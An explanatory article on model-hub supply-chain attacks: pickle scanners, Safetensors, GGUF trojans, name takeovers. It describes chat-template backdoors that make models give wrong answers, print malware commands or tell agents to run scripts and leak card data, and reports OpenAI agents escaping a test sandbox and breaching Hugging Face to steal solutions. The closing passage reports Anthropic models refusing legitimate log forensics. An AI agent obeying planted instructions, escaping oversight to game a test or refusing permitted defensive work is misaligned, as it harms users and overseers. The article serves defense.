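A function's name often isn't enough to tell an attack from normal loading. YOLO models, which detect objects in images, use `getattr`, a function that fetches a named part of a Python object, to retrieve part of their network. An attacker can use the same function to retrieve something dangerous. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes that code inside model weights isn't always malicious, and that JFrog's scanner for the hub examines the code for malicious use.

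Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, applies the same idea to pickle. It lets the ordinary loading library open the file, then takes over just before the library would run the pickle's instructions, so it examines the same instructions that would have run on the user's machine. DITTO works through these instructions, but it records the risky ones, such as imports and function calls, instead of running them. It then drops steps that involve only functions on PyTorch's approved list, which shortens the average record from 2,995 steps to 404. A language model assesses whether the remaining steps look like the normal rebuilding of a model or an attack.

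DITTO made one malicious model file easy to judge by reducing its 258 steps to two. The first imported `eval`, which runs text as Python code, and the second called it on text the attacker had supplied.

Qin and colleagues ran DITTO three times on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. It missed no malicious files and wrongly flagged seven harmless ones on average, a false-alarm rate of 0.7%. PickleScan also missed none of the malicious files it managed to scan, but it flagged 28.7% of the harmless ones. Fickling, the approved-list scanner from Trail of Bits, flagged 99.5% of the harmless files, too many for its alarms to be of much use, because its default list leaves out most of the functions that machine-learning libraries use.

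DITTO's results depend heavily on which language model it uses. The main tests used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 malicious files, which were demonstrations that did no real damage, and with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it made no mistakes. DeepSeek's false alarms included seven files that it classified as malicious even though its own reasoning concluded they were harmless. An attacker could also plant text in a file to mislead the language model. DITTO withstood an attempt at this, but Qin and colleagues describe the test as preliminary.

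Ali and Case's ModelShield instead runs the model and records its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. Just loading a model can cause thousands of these calls, so ModelShield tags each one with the loading or inference step that triggered it. It then searches for 195 suspicious sequences of calls. One is opening a private key file, reading it, connecting to an outside address and sending data there, and opening the file isn't enough by itself to raise an alarm.

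The tool has to see something happen, and this is its main weakness. Ali and Case tested ModelShield and several others on the models that Kellas and colleagues had collected:

| Tool | How it decides | Malicious models missed, of 84 | Harmless models flagged or blocked, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Lists of dangerous and safe functions | 5 | 16 |
| ModelScan | List of dangerous functions | 9 | 16 |
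| PickleBall | Approved functions for each library | 0 | 51 |
| ModelShield | Behavior while the model runs | 37 | 0 |

PickleScan raises false alarms on 6% of harmless models here, compared with 28.7% in Qin and colleagues' test. The two teams used different collections of models, and Qin and colleagues probably also counted warnings about unknown functions as alarms.

Of the 37 models that ModelShield missed, 23 ran without doing anything it classifies as malicious, and 16 of those only printed a message. Ali and Case argue that none of the misses was a classification error, because there was no malicious behavior to classify. That is reasonable for a file that prints "hello", but less convincing for the four files written for Windows. Those did nothing because ModelShield runs on Linux, but they would run on a Windows user's machine. A more careful attacker could write code that waits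 for a certain date or input. A scanner that reads the file instead of running it might spot that code, so Ali and Case recommend using both methods.

Ali and Case ran ModelShield on 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between March 25 and May 5, 2026, and it detected 41 malicious ones. PickleScan detected only 23 of these. One of the 41 posed as a Qwen model that should have had about 300 megabytes of weights, but its weight file was 10 kilobytes and opened a reverse shell. Users had downloaded the model 108 times in three days, and none of Hugging Face's scanners had flagged it.

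### False alarms across a whole hub

DITTO's false-alarm rate of 0.7% would still produce many false alarms across Hugging Face, which has about 3 million model repositories, very few of them malicious. In Qin and colleagues' count, 9.3% of repositories had pickle files, with about ten in each, which averages 0.95 pickle files per repository overall. If the rest of the hub is similar, it holds about 2.9 million pickle files, and running DITTO on all of them would wrongly flag about 20,000.

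Ali and Case found 41 malicious models among 105,000, which would correspond to about 1,170 on the whole hub. Even if DITTO caught all of them, it would raise 17 false alarms for each malicious model. Ali and Case class only two of the 41 as real-world malware. At that rate, the hub would have fewer than 60 such models, and DITTO would raise about 350 false alarms for each. PickleScan, with a false alarm rate of 28.7%, would raise more than 800,000 false alarms.

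The rates from these samples may not hold for the whole hub, but scanners have produced similarly many false alarms in practice. Ali and Case checked 10,000 models with four scanners that read files without running them. Together the scanners flagged 565 models. Manual inspection of all 565 confirmed that 8 were malicious, which is about 70 false alarms for each malicious model.

Hugging Face's own warnings have the same problem. Of the files Qin and colleagues collected, 8,859 had a result from the hub's pickle scan, which labeled 2,998 of them "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Qin and colleagues inspected the 21 "unsafe" files and found them all harmless. Most were YOLO models that used `getattr`. These files came from popular repositories, where malware is probably rarer than among new uploads from unknown accounts, so the label may be more accurate elsewhere. But YOLO users who have repeatedly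 seen the label on harmless models have little reason to take it seriously.

ModelShield's zero false alarms would solve this problem if the result held at scale. Running it at that scale looks practical, since one copy can check about 4,856 models a day and 20 copies could check 3 million in about a month. But the result comes from 252 harmless models, which are too few to measure such a small rate. A tool that wrongly flags 0.7% of harmless models, the same rate as DITTO, would have about a one-in-six chance of raising no false alarms on 252 of them.

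## Trojans in GGUF files and what data-only formats prevent

Scanning and restricted loading both deal with files that may contain instructions. Hugging Face also developed Safetensors, a format that cannot contain them. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* explains that the company wanted a way to share weights that couldn't run code. Safetensors is now the hub's default format for distributing models, although many popular repositories still contain pickle files.

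In November 2026, a researcher found Windows malware in models stored as GGUF, the single-file format for running models locally. Nothing in those files could start by itself, so the attackers relied on users and AI agents to run a command, which a safe file format doesn't prevent.

### What a Safetensors file contains

A Safetensors file begins with eight bytes that give the length of its header. The header is text in JSON, a common notation for structured data, and can be at most 100 MB long. It lists the name, number type, shape and position of each array. The arrays' numbers fill the rest of the file.

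The example in Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* includes a 2-by-2 array named "embedding". It holds four 32-bit numbers of four bytes each, or 16 bytes in total. In its most compact form, a file with only this array takes 89 bytes:

| Part | Content | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 65 | 8 |
| Header | `{"embedding":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}` | 65 |
| Numbers | Four 32-bit numbers | 16 |

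The two values in `data_offsets` mean that the array runs from byte 0 to byte 16 of the numbers. The reading program checks that the first array starts at 0 and that each later one starts where the previous one ended, so arrays can't overlap or leave gaps. It also multiplies the array's dimensions by the number of bytes per number (2 × 2 × 4) and checks that the result matches the 16 bytes claimed. It then checks that the last array ends where the file ends. If someone appends one byte, the program rejects the file because the header accounts for only 16 of the 17 bytes that follow it.

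### The security audit

Until 2023 the library didn't make that last check. Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and the AI company Stability AI hired Trail of Bits to audit it, and two consultants spent a week on the audit that March. In *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023) reported that anyone could add data after the last array and the file would still be valid.

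This allowed one file to be valid in two formats. A company might check a file as a harmless Safetensors model, while another of its programs opened it as a Keras model with a backdoor. The auditors made four such files and hid them in their own report, which is both a PDF and a ZIP archive.

The audit had ten findings, none of high severity. One was that a header could list the same array twice. Hugging Face's library rejects such a header, but many other JSON readers silently keep either the first or the last entry, so two programs could load different weights from one file. Malicious pickles got past PickleScan in a similar way, because two programs read the same file differently. Another finding was that Hugging Face's script for converting PyTorch models to Safetensors opened the old pickle file without restrictions. Converting a malicious model could therefore run its code, even though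 the new file would be safe.

Dahlgren and colleagues counted nine of the ten findings as resolved by late April. Some of the fixes were modest. The conversion script got a warning and a confirmation prompt, and Hugging Face dealt with the duplicate entries by improving the documentation. But the library now rejects files with extra data at the end.

EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the auditors found no way to make the library run an attacker's code. For such a simple format, that is good evidence of safety, even from a short audit. The title is stronger than the text, which includes the caveat that nobody can prove the absence of flaws.

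### How GGUF differs

GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a widely used program for running language models locally. A GGUF file starts with a short header and metadata, which includes the model's settings, vocabulary and chat template. A table of tensors (arrays of numbers) follows, and then the weights.

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) explains that programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio read only the parts of a GGUF file that the header points to. They ignore anything after the last tensor, so an attacker can attach a whole program there. The model still loads and answers as before, and the user gets no warning.

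GGUF users are also accustomed to downloading from strangers. Model makers usually publish only the full-precision weights, and other people make most of the quantized copies. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories on Hugging Face in April 2026.

### The five malicious models

On November 26, 2026, Düzgün, who publishes as part of a security project called Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) gives the downloads up to the following day, which add up to 2,428:

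| Model | Downloads | What the attacker added |
|---|---|---|
| Mir2k/Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated-GGUF | 1,488 | A Windows trojan, and a template that makes the model print a command |
| Mir2k/Inkling-2-Mini-Uncensored-GGUF | 458 | The same, with the trojan compressed |
| Three models from timdedid | 482 | A template with instructions for AI agents |

All five names advertised a model that refuses fewer requests than the original ("abliterated" is a term for this). KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) notes that such versions often don't come from the original maker, so users also have to trust whoever altered them.

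Mir2k's trojan, ollie, gives an attacker remote control of a Windows machine. It steals passwords saved in browsers, looks for cryptocurrency wallets, can record keystrokes and the webcam, and mines cryptocurrency when the machine is idle. At 11.47 MB, it is easy to overlook in a model file. A model with nine billion four-bit weights takes up 4.5 GB, so adding ollie would make the file about 0.25% larger.

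In one model, Mir2k put half a megabyte of filler after the trojan, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would miss it. In the other, compression removed the byte patterns that scanners use to recognize a Windows program. According to ThreatRoundup, neither antivirus software nor pickle scanners flagged either file.

Nothing reads the program hidden in the model file, so Mir2k needed someone to start it. The account uploaded the models on November 22 and 24 with ordinary chat templates, then replaced the templates on November 26. The new ones added a hidden message, in French, instructing the model to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language. If the user copied and ran that line, it found the model file on the disk, extracted ollie and started it. Mir2k revised the templates again that day, changing the command to search all of the user's folders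 for the model instead of only a fixed download location.

The account timdedid targeted AI agents instead. Its three models were identical copies of a small Qwen model. If the user's latest message contained "What is", the template added a fake system directive telling any agent that could use PowerShell to download a script from a website and run it in a hidden window. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

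### Why loading the files infected nobody

When a user loaded one of Mir2k's models, ollie stayed unread at the end of the file. The model then printed a command, but only the user could run it. The attack in timdedid's models could work only if the user had an agent with access to PowerShell, the model followed the false directive, and the agent had permission to run the result.

A GGUF file contains a chat template, so it isn't purely data. But llama.cpp and similar programs render templates in a restricted engine that blocks access to the operating system. JFrog knows of only one public case in which loading a GGUF file could run code through its template. That was a flaw in older versions of llama-cpp-python, a library for using llama.cpp from Python, and neither attacker relied on it.

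The "2400+ victims" in the title of Düzgün's report is misleading because, as Düzgün explains in the report, Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Not everyone who downloaded a Mir2k model was exposed to the command, because anyone who did so before November 26 got the trojan with a harmless template. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, put the total at 2,807 downloads by November 28, but nobody knows how many machines the attackers infected.

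Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by November 29. A copy of timdedid's model was still available that day on Ollama, another site that distributes models for local use, and had 173 downloads. KIberblick identified the copy without downloading it, by comparing its published hash with that of the malicious file.

Safetensors would have kept ollie out of the model file, because its loader rejects trailing data. The templates would still have worked, because a Safetensors repository carries the same kind of template in a separate file, and a model instructed to begin every answer with a certain line will print that line whatever format its weights are in. The attacker doesn't need to hide a program in the model, since a printed command can download one, as timdedid's command did. Hiding the program there mainly avoids a suspicious download that a company's network might have blocked.

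### Earlier experiments with malicious templates

More than a year earlier, *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025), a July 2025 report from the company Pillar Security, had shown how to hide instructions in GGUF templates. The later study by Fogel and colleagues measured how well the method works on 18 models.

The altered template produces exactly the same text as the original unless the user's latest message contains a trigger phrase. If it does, the template puts a hidden instruction at the start of the text, before any instructions from the company running the model. The change takes fewer than ten lines and creates a backdoor without training the model or changing its weights.

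In one test, the trigger was "please answer precisely" and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. The researchers asked each model 500 factual questions with the original template and 500 with the altered one, then repeated both runs with the trigger phrase added. Average accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the altered template was used with the trigger phrase. Either one alone changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average. One model, asked what Tesla's father had wanted him to become, correctly answered a priest without the backdoor but a medical doctor with it.

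Among the Llama models, the larger ones were more accurate normally and less accurate under attack:

| Llama model | Accuracy with original template | Accuracy with backdoor triggered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 71.8% | 19.2% |
| 3 billion | 91.6% | 10.2% |
| 8 billion | 96.0% | 7.2% |
| 70 billion | 97.2% | 0.2% |

The likely reason is that a model trained to follow instructions also follows hidden ones, and better models do so more reliably. Qwen3-4B was an exception, still answering 67.6% of the questions correctly under attack, and Fogel and colleagues say they haven't established that skill at following instructions is the cause.

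They also attacked agents, including a web-browsing agent shopping in a mock store. Its template reacted to the words "Card Number" and "CVV" on the checkout page. In all four trials that reached the checkout, the agent sent the card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. In three trials without a checkout, it sent nothing.

Results on a standard set of agent tasks were more mixed. The attack succeeded in 61% of cases with Mistral-8B and 69% with GPT-OSS-20B, but in only 19% with Qwen3-8B, which often reached its token limit while reasoning or considered only the user's request. The models from timdedid were much smaller members of the same Qwen3 family, so timdedid's attack may often have failed even on agents with full PowerShell access.

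Defenses designed to catch malicious instructions in emails and web pages helped little, because the template adds its text to the system message instead. One defense reduced the attack's success rate on Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several poisoned models to Hugging Face, whose scanners flagged none of them. The researchers had reported the problem in June 2025. Hugging Face replied that it wasn't a vulnerability in its system, and LM Studio replied that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download.

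### Replacing or checking the template

Users can do such a review because a template is short, readable text. They can also replace the template in the model file with the `--chat-template-file` option in llama.cpp, which loads one from a separate file. ThreatRoundup recommends that teams use this option to supply a template they have reviewed. The replacement must match the format the model was trained on, or the answers get worse, so the original maker's template is the obvious choice. With that template, Mir2k's models would not have received the instruction to print the command.

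Another option is to compare the embedded template with the original maker's. Fogel and colleagues' published tool does this line by line, which shows any added block but also flags harmless changes, such as the two lines jondale altered in Ai2's template. The *ggufdoctor* page on PyPI describes a tool that runs both templates on a fixed set of conversations and compares the results. This ignores differences that have no effect, but it can miss a backdoor if none of the conversations contains the trigger.

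Hugging Face could do much of this checking for everyone. Fogel and colleagues found only 3,130 distinct templates in the 1.8 million GGUF files they counted. A small team could read that many, and Hugging Face could then recognize approved templates by their hashes and hold new ones for review. Automated scanning for suspicious patterns would take less work, but attackers can disguise the trigger. The developers of one such scanner, Canary, report 24 dangerous templates among more than 130,000. Twenty tried to run code, and four manipulated the model's answers.

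GGUF loaders could also adopt Safetensors' check for trailing data. Düzgün released a tool, gguf-radar, that looks for such data and rebuilds the file without it, leaving the weights unchanged. KIberblick advises reading the tool's code before using it, since it was published only on November 27. Checking for trailing data would not find malware hidden in the weights. In 2021, EvilModel showed that malware could be stored in their least significant bits, where it looks like ordinary numbers in any format.

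Pinning a revision would have protected Mir2k's early users from the changed template, but the trojan would still have been on their disks. ThreatRoundup recommends that people who run agents use a disposable virtual machine that holds none of their real accounts.

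## Reused names and look-alike repositories

Many programs automatically fetch a model from an address that a developer wrote into the code long ago. Someone else can take over the account named in that address without any change to the code.

In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that when someone deleted a Hugging Face account, a stranger could take over its name by registering it. An earlier report by Legit Security, cited in *Models Are Codes* (2024), called a similar takeover "AI Jacking".

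### How a stranger takes over an address

Saraf and Balassiano use the example of a fictional company, DentalAI, whose model toothfAIry finds cavities in dental images. Clinics and software developers have built DentalAI/toothfAIry into their products. The takeover has four steps:

1. DentalAI deletes its account. The model disappears, and programs that request it get a "not found" error.
2. Hugging Face makes the name DentalAI available again.
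3. A stranger registers an organization named DentalAI and uploads an altered model named toothfAIry.
4. Programs that request DentalAI/toothfAIry start working again, with the stranger's files.

The error after the first step gives developers a chance to notice the problem, but they get no error if the owner moves the model first. For example, a larger company, Dentalligence, might buy DentalAI, transfer the models to its own account and then delete the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old address to the new one, so existing products keep working. If a stranger then registers DentalAI and uploads a model under the old name, the redirect stops and Hugging Face serves the stranger's model. SC Media notes that this version is less likely to raise suspicion because the products never stop working.

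If the program opens pickle files without restrictions or allows remote code, the stranger can run code on the machine. Even if it does neither, the stranger can supply a model that misses cavities.

### Google, Microsoft and open-source projects

Vertex AI, Google's service for building and running models, lets customers deploy many Hugging Face models in a few steps. A green check mark means Google has verified that the model can be deployed there. Saraf and Balassiano found several models that still had the check mark even though their authors' accounts no longer existed.

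Researchers registered one of the missing names and uploaded a model that opened a reverse shell. When Vertex AI deployed it, they gained access to the container running the model, which had limited reach into the rest of Google's cloud. The same method worked on Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's equivalent, where it gave them the permissions of the deployed model's service. An attacker could use those permissions to gain initial access to a customer's Azure environment. The researchers removed the malicious code after each test and report no case of anyone else using the method on either service.

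The researchers also searched GitHub for code that downloads Hugging Face models and checked whether the account names in that code were free to register. They found thousands of exposed projects, including some well-known ones, but did not give an exact number. The count is of code repositories, many of which may not be in active use. They also found model addresses with reusable account names in documentation and example notebooks, where the addresses do no harm until someone runs or copies the code.

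Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models whose authors' accounts no longer exist and blocks their deployment. This leaves attackers less time, but the scan might miss someone who registers a deleted name before it runs, because the account would exist again. Unit 42 also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face but describes no fix by either, and in September 2025 it wrote that the risk remained. Kaggle, a data-science site that Google owns, also offered several vulnerable models.

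### Names that only look right

In typosquatting, an attacker registers a name that people could mistake for a well-known one, so the original account doesn't have to disappear first. *typosquatting in package managers* (2025) recounts a 2016 experiment by Nikolai Tschacher, then a bachelor's student, who uploaded software packages with slightly misspelled names. More than 17,000 machines ran the code, about half of them with administrator rights.

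Hugging Face addresses also contain an account name, which imitators can copy. *Practicalities of Malicious Models* (2024), written by someone who had used malicious models in authorized security tests, argues that such attacks were practical mainly because of how organizations worked on the hub. Any user could create an organization under any unused name, including a company's. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes how an attacker could then pass off a compromised model as the company's.

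AI coding assistants can also get the account name wrong. GitHub addresses have the same account/name form as model addresses, and *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) reports that language models gave the wrong account name for 92% of recent trending GitHub projects. Anyone could register some of the invented addresses, and commercial coding assistants downloaded from invented addresses. The 92% figure is for new GitHub projects, so it doesn't measure how often assistants get model addresses wrong.

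### Counting the look-alikes

In June 2025, a team from Beijing University of Technology and Huazhong University of Science and Technology presented the first large study of typosquatting on Hugging Face. They compared the names of about a million models with those of the 100 most downloaded, and dataset names with those of the 100 top trending datasets. They also looked for organizations that imitated others.

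| | Names examined | Flagged as look-alikes | What the team found among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 1,020,755 | 1,574 | 10.4% had suspicious and harmful characteristics |
| Datasets | 219,812 | 625 | 42.2% showed signs of deliberate impersonation, judging from a sample |
| Organizations | 127,011 | 302 | 4.8% showed explicit malicious intent |

The study calls all 1,574 models "potentially malicious", but it found "suspicious and harmful characteristics" in only 10.4% of them, which is about 160 models, or one in 6,000 of those examined. Such characteristics are weaker evidence than showing that the files attack anyone. For the other 1,400 or so models, the evidence is mainly the similar name.

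A similar name is weaker evidence of impersonation for a model than for ordinary software. *I see models being a whole other thing* (2023), a study of how people name models, found that small changes to a name are part of the normal convention. For instance, OLMo-7B-Instruct and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct are successive models from Ai2. The names of quantized copies also usually differ from the original's by only a few letters. A program that looks for near-identical names will flag many of these legitimate models, and it can miss an attacker who follows the convention and invents a plausible new version.

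The comparison also covers only the 100 most popular models, so it can't detect an imitation of the 101st or of a model released last week. The study may therefore have counted too many look-alikes of famous models and missed look-alikes of others.

*TypoSmart* (2025) describes a detector that covers Hugging Face and five software registries. The detector compares names by meaning as well as spelling, then uses other package information to rule out harmless matches. A later version of the paper reports that this cut false alarms by 70.4% compared with earlier work, and that the detector helped remove 3,658 typosquatting packages in one month. Those removals are a total for the company that used the detector, so they don't show how well it works on models.

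### The fake Qwen2 models

Pluto Security found a campaign of this kind in October 2026. Seven accounts had published 31 malicious repositories since September, according to the Russian news report *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026). The repositories posed as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2. The attacker targeted people who run models on GPU servers with the programs Xinference and GPUStack.

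The most downloaded repository, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, contained no model. If the user had turned on `trust_remote_code`, a script installed a program that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker. The script disguised the miner as a Linux system process, restarted it whenever it stopped, and removed rival miners. Some versions also opened a reverse shell. Hugging Face's automated checks didn't flag the repository, because the attack was in ordinary Python code.

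Pluto Security found the first wave because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the accounts, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. The attacker later added a version with a script that could break out of its container and take over the server. When Antipov's report appeared on October 31, a copy of the main fake model was still available from another account.

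"qwen2-tiny" is a believable name for a small Qwen2 model and isn't a misspelling of another name. Only the account name shows that the model didn't come from Alibaba.

### What downloads and likes are worth

By October 28, qwen2-tiny had 28,412 downloads, which would make most models look well tested. Pluto Security cautions that this isn't the number of infected servers. It estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000. If every download had infected a server, the attacker would have earned about 18 cents per server, so most downloads probably led to little or no mining.

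Attackers can also fake a repository's popularity. In May 2026, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* reported a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. The copy reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. Of those likes, 657 came from accounts whose names fit one of two machine-generated patterns, such as a first name, a last name and three digits. HiddenLayer concludes that the download and like counts were almost certainly inflated.

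The model card was nearly identical to OpenAI's, but it told users to run a file from the repository. On Windows, the file installed a program that stole browser passwords and looked for cryptocurrency wallets.

Even genuine downloads are weak evidence of safety, because many are automated and few people inspect the files. A stranger who took over DentalAI/toothfAIry would get genuine downloads from every product that still used the address.

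### Testing the remedies

Hugging Face could stop the takeover of deleted accounts by retiring their names permanently. Programs that request a deleted model would then keep getting an error, and redirects for transferred models would keep working. The main drawback is that nobody else could use the name, even for a legitimate purpose. Hugging Face could reduce this drawback by retiring a name only if people had downloaded its models, though it would then have to decide how many downloads are enough. Retiring names would not prevent look-alikes, because an imitator picks a name that nobody has used.

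Hugging Face's *Advanced Security* describes a verified badge for organizations, tied to their internet domain name, which helps users distinguish them from look-alikes. In *Organization email domain pending verification*, KhalidF asked why an application was still pending and was told that the company regularly reviews organizations' email domains. The badge is separate from the "verified" label beside a commit.

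The badge is good evidence that an organization controls a domain, but users still have to know which domain is the right one. If a company closes and lets its domain lapse, a stranger might be able to buy the domain and register the account. Many honest publishers are individuals with no organization to verify, so a missing badge proves little. A program that downloads a model by its address doesn't check badges.

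Revision pins do work automatically. Suppose a clinic's software requests DentalAI/toothfAIry at a commit hash that its developers recorded while the real DentalAI owned the account. The result depends on what has happened to the account since:

| State of the account | Without a pin | With the pin |
|---|---|---|
| DentalAI still owns it and has published an update | The updated model | The recorded version |
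| DentalAI has deleted it | An error | An error |
| A stranger has registered it and uploaded an altered model | The altered model | An error |

The last request fails because the stranger's version has a different commit hash. The stranger could also upload DentalAI's original history, but the software would then find the recorded commit and receive the original files.

A pinned hash doesn't protect the clinic if it adopts the model after the takeover, because its developers would then record the hash of the stranger's version. Pinning a branch or tag doesn't help either, since the stranger can create one with the same name. A pin also can't restore a deleted model, which is one reason Saraf and Balassiano recommend keeping a copy in storage the company controls. They also advise searching the company's code, including comments and default settings, for model addresses whose account names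 anyone could register.

A pin also covers only the files in the repository. The fake Privacy Filter included a script whose `_verify_checksum_integrity` function fetched commands from a public text-sharing site. The attacker could change those commands without changing the repository, so a user who had pinned it would still have run the latest ones.

Another proposal, *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (McCann, 2026), records which registry, or download site, served each file. The registry adds its own signature to the publisher's. The user keeps a fingerprint of the registry's key and a list of which registries may supply which names, and the installer rejects files from the wrong registry. McCann designed this for software packages and found that none of eight package systems, including PyPI and npm, had all the necessary parts.

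Checkmarx's *AI Model Confusion* describes an attack on code that is meant to load a model from the user's own disk. In the transformers library, the same command accepts either a folder or a hub address. If a developer writes `models/classifier` and the folder is missing, the library can treat "models" as an account name and look for the model on Hugging Face. A rule allowing this model to come only from the company's own registry would block the download.

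In the DentalAI takeover, by contrast, the registry's signature would be valid because Hugging Face did serve the stranger's files. Only checking the publisher's signature against DentalAI's old key could reveal the change of owner. McCann excludes typosquatting from the design because in that case the registry serves exactly the repository that the user requested.

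## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

Scan labels, badges and commit hashes come from the hub, so users also depend on the security of the hub's systems. In July 2026, an intruder spent about two days inside Hugging Face's production servers after uploading a malicious dataset.

The intruders turned out to be OpenAI models that had escaped from their test environment through a previously unknown flaw in its software-package server. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well AI agents find and exploit software flaws. Hugging Face's technical timeline of the attack, quoted at length in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), concludes that the agents were trying to cheat. They guessed that the hub might hold the test's solutions and broke in to steal them.

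### How a dataset let the agents in

When someone uploads a dataset, Hugging Face's servers open it to show its first rows on the site. The agents attacked the programs that do this, called workers. According to Elastic, the agents first tried to make a worker fetch data from internal cloud addresses, but a list of permitted addresses blocked the requests.

On July 11, an agent tried a file in HDF5, a format for scientific data. An HDF5 file can hold an array's numbers or point to another file that holds them. The agent's dataset pointed to `/proc/self/environ`, where Linux lists a program's environment variables. The worker opened that file on its own machine and returned the contents as rows of the dataset. The contents included credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. None of this required running code from the dataset, so a format that holds no code wouldn't have prevented it.

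The agents then used template injection to run code, the same kind of attack as in the fake Llama model's chat template. A dataset can include a description of where its pieces are, and the worker rendered parts of that description as a Jinja template without a sandbox. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran code on 41 workers this way. A script on the workers checked a public Hugging Face dataset every five seconds for new commands and uploaded the results to the same dataset.

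From one worker, an agent gained full control of the machine the worker ran on. It also read a secret belonging to the tool that Hugging Face uses to manage access to its clusters, which are groups of machines that run its software. Less than 13 hours after first running code on a single worker, the agents had gained administrator-level access to one cluster and, in another, created a container with access to its host machine's files. They also used stolen credentials to connect an outside machine to the company's private network, which gave them access to its source code.

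Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks them down by day:

| Date | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | 3,779 | Escaping the sandbox and setting up remote control |
| July 10 | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| July 11 | 7,677 | Moving through clusters and networks |
| July 12 | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
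| July 13 | 1,130 | Copying data out, keeping access and cleaning up |

The count starts two days before the break-in because it includes the agents' actions on an outside machine they used as a base. Most of the actions failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's timeline, pointed out that the agents made every destructive request to the cloud provider in a mode that only simulates the result.

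### What the agents reached

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. The company was still checking whether the agents had reached customer data. By July 27, it had concluded that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared connected to ExploitGym or CyberGym, a similar test. The only customer records they read were technical data about dataset searches.

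OpenAI later reported that the agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and collected credentials for its private network, cloud accounts and messaging platform. The code and credentials were Hugging Face's own, so this is consistent with the count of five customer datasets.

Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, the applications that people host on the site. It also verified that its container images and published software packages were clean. The second finding is stronger because the company checked the images and packages themselves, although the disclosure doesn't explain how. For the millions of public repositories, investigators looked for signs of tampering but could examine only the actions they recovered.

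It is still fairly good evidence. The agents were looking for test solutions and had no apparent reason to alter anyone's model. They also did little to hide their traces, so Hugging Face could compare logs from the agents' outside base with its own. An intruder quietly planting one backdoor would have been much harder to trace.

But the finding doesn't show that the agents couldn't tamper with anything. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that someone may have had the access needed to change a software package even if no unauthorized package went out. On July 13, an agent modified one of Hugging Face's private source repositories. It opened a draft proposal to merge the change, and this triggered an automated job that contacted an outside server. The change never reached a release.

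The agents could also write to the hub as ordinary users. One of them had found 14 users' access credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts could write to the hub, and shared the credentials with the other agents. Such leaks are common. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reported 221,303 working credentials for various services in the hub's public datasets. Some of these credentials would have let someone push code into widely installed software.

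### What write access would permit

An intruder with one user's write token can replace that user's models. Anyone who then loads one of them without pinning a commit hash gets the replacement.

Access to the hub's signing material is more serious. Hugging Face's servers use it to produce tokens that identify the user making a request. During the intrusion, an agent forged such a token and downloaded a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account. OpenAI describes only a download, but if an intruder could forge tokens that also allow writing, it could publish an altered model from Ai2's real account, with the genuine account name and any verified badge.

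The clean result for the published packages is important because an intruder who could publish new versions of Hugging Face's libraries wouldn't need to alter a model. Malicious code in an update would run on the machines of people who installed it, whatever models they used.

An intruder who controlled the servers that deliver files could also target particular users. The servers could send one company an altered model and everyone else the original, so other people's checks would find nothing. The intruder could also change the hashes and "Safe" labels on the page. A pin would help only if the user's software recomputed the hashes instead of accepting whatever the hub sent. A publisher's signature would still expose the change if the user had obtained the publisher's public key from somewhere other than the hub.

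### The investigation and the repairs

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion partly through a language model that sorts its security alerts. It then wanted AI agents to work through the log of more than 17,000 events, but at first had trouble finding a model that would do it. Forlini reports that Anthropic's Opus and Fable models refused much of the work because of their safety guardrails. The log was full of real attack commands, and the guardrails couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out.

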